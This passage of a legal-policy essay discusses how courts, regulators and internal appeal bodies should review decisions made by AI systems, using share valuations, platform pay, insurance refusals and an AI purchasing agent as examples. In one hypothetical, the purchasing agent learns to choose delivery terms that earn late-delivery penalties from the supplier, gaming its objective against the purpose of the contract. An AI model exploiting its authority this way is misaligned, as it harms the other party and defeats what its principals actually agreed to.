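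A US federal court reasoned this way in May 2026, as *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports. Staff of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had given ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. The government argued that ChatGPT had merely provided context. The court held that the classifications were the government's own because its staff had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. That was a constitutional case, but the reasoning applies equally well to a platform that writes the instructions for its pay system.

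It is harder to establish that parties consented to a model's judgment than to a person's. People who appoint an accountant know roughly what to expect, but they know much less about a model unless they have tried it on similar companies or seen how its past valuations compared with real prices. If only the buyer has tested it, the seller's signature is a weak reason to review the model's valuation leniently.

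Conflicts of interest depend on who gains from the model's mistakes and whether that party can influence the model. Even if nobody interferes, a vendor's independence is weaker evidence of a neutral result than an accountant's. If different accountants err in different directions, a generous tolerance for error does little harm overall. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, points out that human bias is spread across many decision-makers, whom the parties can challenge individually, whereas one AI system can repeat the same bias at scale.

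Where a market price or a later event shows what the right answer was, judges can correct mistakes fairly reliably, which favours stricter review. But the parties can also use such a benchmark to test a system before they sign, which gives their consent more weight. AI strengthens this second point because a vendor can test its model on thousands of past sales that it was not trained on, whereas no accountant could be tested on that many. Where there is no benchmark, as with a bonus, the judge's figure may be no better than the system's, so review should concentrate on what went into the decision.

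Experts have also earned some leeway by giving reasons that a specialist can check. A model's stated reason may not be the real one, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) also warns. The leeway should therefore cover calculations and comparable sales, but not an untested statement that the system ignored a worker's union membership. Whittaker's article for SCL suggests that a court could also ask whether it was reasonable to choose an opaque system, given the possible harm and the cost of a more explainable one. That is a sensible question to ask of a company that chose the system alone.

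The stakes matter at least as much when AI makes the decision. An overcharge can be repaid with interest, but an insurer cannot give a patient back the months in which her illness got worse. One bad setting in an AI system can also cause thousands of refusals before anyone hears the first appeal.

The argument from finality has weakened because a second model can now give a second opinion for almost nothing. Parties accept an expert's mistakes partly because another opinion costs money and delays the deal. But somebody still has to decide which answer is right, which reduces the saving.

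### If no person answers for the result

Meliniotis would not have courts defer to an autonomous AI system, however well it performed on these factors. He argues that English courts defer to experts because they trust human skill, judgement and accountability. A model has no professional standing and cannot answer for its decision. Accuracy would not be enough, because he requires a responsible human author. On his view, a clause that makes a model's decision binding is neither an arbitration agreement nor an expert determination clause, and courts should refuse on public policy grounds to enforce it as an ordinary contract term.

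This is a serious objection to letting AI judge disputes, which is the subject of his article. The system he has in mind receives rival submissions in a construction dispute, weighs evidence and law, and decides who is right. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) similarly concludes that the current federal statute in the United States does not allow courts to enforce an arbitral award made without human involvement.

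The objection is much weaker for a valuation. Meliniotis accepts clauses that take an input such as an interest rate or a commodity index from an outside source, and contrasts them with clauses that fix the outcome of a dispute. A share price lies between the two, because valuing a company takes judgement but does not decide which party has broken the contract. All parties who appoint a valuer commit themselves before they know the answer, so his objection to doing so is not specific to AI. And if Kleinschmidt is right that a determination binds because the parties promised each other to accept it, a model's determination binds them for the same reason.

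A vendor that undertakes to value the shares for both sides can still be held accountable for the result, like the organisation behind the computerised car valuations in Germany. Where the vendor refuses any responsibility, Meliniotis's argument is stronger, and a court should be slower to infer that the parties meant to accept gross errors.

His own article offers a workable alternative for whole disputes, in which the parties let the system propose a decision, read it and then agree to it as a settlement. He thinks courts should enforce such settlements. The American Arbitration Association also keeps a person in charge, by having a human arbitrator revise and issue the awards that its "AI Arbitrator" drafts in construction cases decided on documents. Meliniotis fears that the human arbitrator will merely publish the draft, and *ARIHQ* shows that a court may annul an award if it finds that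 the arbitrator handed over the decision.

### How strict review can make decisions worse

Strict review can introduce errors because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions and gets 95 per cent right. One reviewer examines every decision closely, corrects 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the sound decisions. Another acts only when she sees a plain error, corrects 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 0.5 per cent of the sound decisions.

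| | No review | Strict review | Plain errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 600 | 400 |
| Sound decisions overturned | 0 | 950 | 95 |
| Right in the end | 19,000 (95%) | 18,650 (93.25%) | 19,305 (96.5%) |

The strict reviewer finds more errors but leaves the decisions worse than she found them, because there are 19 sound decisions for every wrong one. If *a* is the share of decisions that are right at the start, *c* the share of errors corrected and *f* the share of sound decisions overturned, review improves accuracy only if

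(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*.

With these error rates, strict review does more good than harm only if the system is right less than about 92 per cent of the time, and it does better than lenient review only if the system is right less than about 82 per cent of the time. The case for leaving AI decisions alone therefore gets stronger as the systems improve.

The 95 per cent accuracy figure covers all the decisions, but a court or an appeal body sees only the ones that people challenge. If half of those are wrong, strict review raises the share of right answers from 50 to 77.5 per cent, while lenient review raises it to only about 70 per cent. A reviewer who should not look afresh at decisions in routine checks can therefore be right to do so on appeal. Challenged decisions may also be harder to judge, which would raise the reviewer's error rate.

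The table also gives all errors equal weight. If the 20,000 decisions are refusals of treatment, the strict reviewer gives 200 more patients the treatment they should have had, but she makes the insurer pay for 855 more treatments that it did not owe. Strict review is worth it if a wrongful refusal is more than about 4.3 times as bad as an unnecessary payment. Strict review is therefore almost certainly justified for suspected cancer, but it may not be for an expensive drug with little benefit.

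Nobody knows reviewers' true error rates for most kinds of review. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI in court decisions, found that judges often override risk scores, but that there is little evidence of when this helps. Research cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that people monitoring a system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. *Better Together?* (2025) is more favourable. In a field experiment on child protection, staff who used an algorithm made decisions that led to smaller disparities by race and income in who was investigated than following the algorithm alone would have. An organisation should measure its reviewers' error rates before it relies on their reviews.

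### What only a bulk check can find

Lenient review of single decisions can miss consistent bias, and changing the tolerance won't fully fix this. As the car valuations showed, a system can favour one side in most of its decisions while nearly every decision stays within the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance would catch more of these decisions but also let people reopen many that were merely imprecise.

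It is better to check the decisions together. Suppose a neutral valuer revalues 100 of the dealer's cars, picked at random. If the model's errors and the valuer's each have a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the average gap between them has a 95 per cent interval of

± 1.96 × √(10² + 10²) / √100 ≈ ± 2.8 percentage points.

A bias of 10 per cent would produce an interval of about 7 to 13 per cent, which is strong evidence of bias. For a single car, the interval is about 28 points either way, so the comparison proves almost nothing. Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that the valuer shares, so the check should not come from a second model trained on the same price guide.

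The contract should specify what follows from the result. It could require the parties to adjust every price in that period by the same percentage if the average gap exceeds 3 per cent. Without such a clause, a court may find that each individual price is still binding.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) offers the most developed proposal for review of this kind. It would replace courts' deference to the expertise of US government agencies with "deference to audit". An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, data, test results, monitoring and changes. If the agency also obtained independent verification, courts would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, but not by arguing generally that AI is untrustworthy.

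He argues that this would be cheaper than reviewing each decision, because one audit can serve thousands of them. He admits that the idea fails if the cost of audits grows as fast as the systems' complexity. Private contracts raise a further problem, because a platform or an insurer profits from its own errors and would usually pay the auditor. Courts should therefore defer to an audited system's decisions if the system is neutral and both sides chose it. If the system belongs to one party, the audit should count as evidence that the party can use to meet its burden of proof.

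Bulk checks can also miss an absurd decision about one unusual person, because a system can make such a decision and still be accurate on average. Only someone who looks at that person's file will notice it.

### Four decisions

The right combination of individual and bulk review depends on the decision.

| Decision | Review of a single decision | Check in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Share price from a model both sides chose | Mandate strictly, price only for gross error | The vendor's past valuations against actual sale prices |
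| Pay set by a platform's system | Fairness, with the burden of proof on the platform | Pay across workers, repeated after each important change |
| Refusal of treatment by an insurer's system | A fresh decision by a qualified person | A random sample, including refusals that nobody appealed |
| Delivery terms chosen by a purchasing agent | Agreed limits strictly, otherwise purpose and good faith | Total cost to the supplier each quarter |

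#### The share sale

If the seller and the buyer tested the valuation model together and agreed on its version and inputs, nearly every factor favours deference. A court should check strictly whether the model did the agreed task, because everything else depends on the parties' consent to that task. It should overturn the price only if it is far from what the evidence supports, whether or not the error is easy to see.

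The model should also give reasons that a specialist can check, but they need not be long. According to Adams, the judge in *Nawaz-Khan* held that an expert who must give reasons need only deal briefly with the main issues, as long as the reader can understand why he decided as he did. For a share price, the reasons should cover the method, the main figures and the comparable sales.

English law would bind the seller to even a gross error, if it was honest, unless the contract had a manifest error clause. One justification for this rule is that she could sue a negligent valuer instead, but that doesn't apply if an AI vendor has excluded its liability. English courts have not relaxed the rule for human experts who are protected from claims, as the barrister in the West Ham case was, so the seller needs to ask for the clause.

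The parties to a single sale have no series of decisions to check for bias. They have to rely on the AI vendor's past valuations, and a vendor that cannot show how these compared with actual sale prices is a poor choice. Some would argue for stricter review because ordinary owners sell a company only once and can hardly judge such evidence. That would be a good reason for a narrower tolerance if the buyer were a professional investor who had used the model 50 times.

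#### The platform worker

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A platform that sets a worker's pay controls the system, writes the terms and keeps what it does not pay out. Ordinary unfairness should be enough for a court to intervene, and the platform should have to prove that the pay is fair.

National laws are often less generous. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees (Eurofound, *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*, 2026), so some drivers may have to rely on contract law instead of employment law. According to Engel, Dutch courts then ask whether a party's conduct was unacceptable, not merely unfair. That test gives too much discretion to a company with such a strong interest in the result.

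A court can review a pay cut without deciding what a delivery is worth, which the platform can argue is a task for legislators or collective bargaining. As the BGH did with gas prices in 2008, the court can start from the pay the worker accepted and ask the platform to justify the cut, as long as it does not treat every small cut the worker overlooked as accepted. A stronger objection is that a driver who sees a fare and takes the trip has agreed to it, like an online shopper. That would defeat a direct claim under section 315, so contract law alone is not enough for platforms that price every trip separately.

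Uber's pay system shows that the outcome of a review can also depend on whether the court examines single decisions or an average. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay and work allocation, found that the company's median cut of the fare rose in the year after it introduced dynamic pricing, and that the cut was as high as 50 per cent on some trips. A spokesman replied that such cuts were "not the case when averaged out over the week". Both statements can be true. A court that looked at one trip might find an extreme result that other trips offset, while a court that looked only at weekly averages could miss a system that steadily pays some drivers less than others. The platform should therefore have to show both its cut of individual trips and the weekly average.

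Drivers are now trying to bring such questions to court collectively. A collective action under Dutch law, mainly for drivers in Britain and the Netherlands, alleges that Uber's pay algorithm breaches the GDPR, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). Uber categorically rejects the allegations. Booth's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (2026) reports that the action also alleges the system has pushed down earnings. Trade secrets may not help Uber much, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in an earlier case that they do not justify withholding information needed to explain algorithmic decisions. When Uber failed to comply with the ruling, the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

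The European Union's Platform Work Directive adds a bulk check by requiring platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how their systems' decisions affect workers. Two years is a long time between evaluations, because a platform can change its software overnight. Caputo's proposal for government agencies includes a useful rule that any change materially affecting outcomes would require a new notice and an updated dossier. A platform could likewise be required to repeat its evaluation whenever an update moves average pay, or the pay of any large group of workers, by more than 2 per cent.

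#### The patient

If a health policy covers medically necessary treatment, the system's decision on a scan is only the insurer's opinion about whether the scan is necessary. The patient did not choose the system, the insurer saves money by refusing, and delay may do permanent harm. A qualified person who has read her file should decide afresh before she needs the scan. A court should then decide on the evidence, without deferring to the system.

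American courts review a health plan administrator's decisions leniently when the plan gives the administrator discretion. This leniency assumes that someone the plan authorised has exercised that discretion. If software refused a scan and a doctor merely released the refusal letter, the court has no exercise of discretion to defer to.

Only refusals should get fresh review, because insurers can reasonably say that reviewing every decision this way would be slow and would raise premiums. A system can approve scans on its own, since a wrong approval costs money but does not hurt the patient. Fresh review is the better rule for appeals, though a harder objection to it is that a good medical model may be more accurate than the doctor who reviews its decision. If so, review will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. But patients who appeal are more likely to have been refused wrongly,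 and a wrongful refusal does much more damage than an unnecessary scan.

#### The purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer orders parts 400 times a year under a contract that lets its AI purchasing agent choose a delivery time of 5 to 15 working days and one of three warehouses. The most expensive combination costs the supplier €300 more per order than the cheapest. The supplier expected to bear about half of this extra cost on average, so it included €60,000 a year in its price. Even if the agent always picks the most expensive combination, the supplier loses only another €60,000 a year.

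Because the agent belongs to one party, German law would presume a duty to choose fairly each time. Two companies that have negotiated the agent's limits themselves do not need that much protection. They would do better to exclude fairness review of individual orders and have a court review only whether the agent stayed within those limits and used its power in good faith and for the agreed purpose.

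The purpose test still matters, because an agent can find uses for its power that nobody planned. Suppose the supplier owes €500 for each late delivery and is late one time in five when it has to reach the remotest warehouse in five days. An agent told to minimise net cost may learn that choosing that warehouse and that deadline earns the manufacturer an average of €100 per order. Both choices are within the contract's limits, but the parties gave the manufacturer the power to make them so that deliveries would suit its production. If the parts then sit in the warehouse for a fortnight, the supplier has good evidence that the power was used for the wrong purpose.

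Even if the manufacturer never intended this, that should not excuse it once its own reports show the penalties rising, because it can change the instruction and keeps collecting the money. Comparing the supplier's costs and penalties each quarter would reveal the pattern much sooner than a dispute over one order would.

### Regulators and internal appeal bodies

Most people affected by an AI decision will never go to court, so these standards have to work outside court too. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts and legislators lack the capacity and insight to control government algorithms from outside, and calls for rules within the agencies. The same is probably true of private companies, whose systems a judge sees only when somebody sues.

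An internal appeal body should decide appeals afresh rather than apply the lenient test that courts use. Judges use that test because the contract gave the decision to someone else, who often knows more about the subject. An insurer's appeals team belongs to the organisation that was given the decision and shares its expertise. If it tests only for irrationality, nobody will review whether the refusal was right. When the team samples decisions that nobody has challenged, it should act only on plain errors.

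Review also needs some independence. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends institutional separation between an AI decision-maker and its reviewer, and independent quasi-judicial bodies where lawsuits are too difficult. The Platform Work Directive protects the staff who oversee a platform's systems from dismissal for doing their job and requires that they have authority to override decisions. Caputo suggests monitoring how often reviewers disagree with a system and how fast they work. A reviewer who never disagrees may be checking a good system, so the company should look at the files before drawing conclusions.

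Regulators are better placed than courts to check decisions in bulk because they can demand data on everyone and need not wait for a claimant. They can also impose penalties that no single claim would justify. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software dismiss drivers, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

Regulators can apply the fairness test with little adjustment. The BGH's 2014 decision on gas connection charges arose from a dispute involving the energy regulator. A regulator that examines 20,000 heating bills can ask whether the increases together exceed the supplier's added costs, and whether customers who rarely switch pay more than others for the same service. The regulator should be more reluctant to interfere with a model that two companies jointly chose, because neither needs its protection, unless the vendor's valuations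 show a bias that affects many other buyers and sellers.

When a regulator or an appeal body finds a fault, it should tell the other. Three successful appeals over the same misread clause are a good reason to recheck every decision in which that clause mattered. A regulator that finds bias should make the company tell the people affected, so they can ask for their cases to be reopened.
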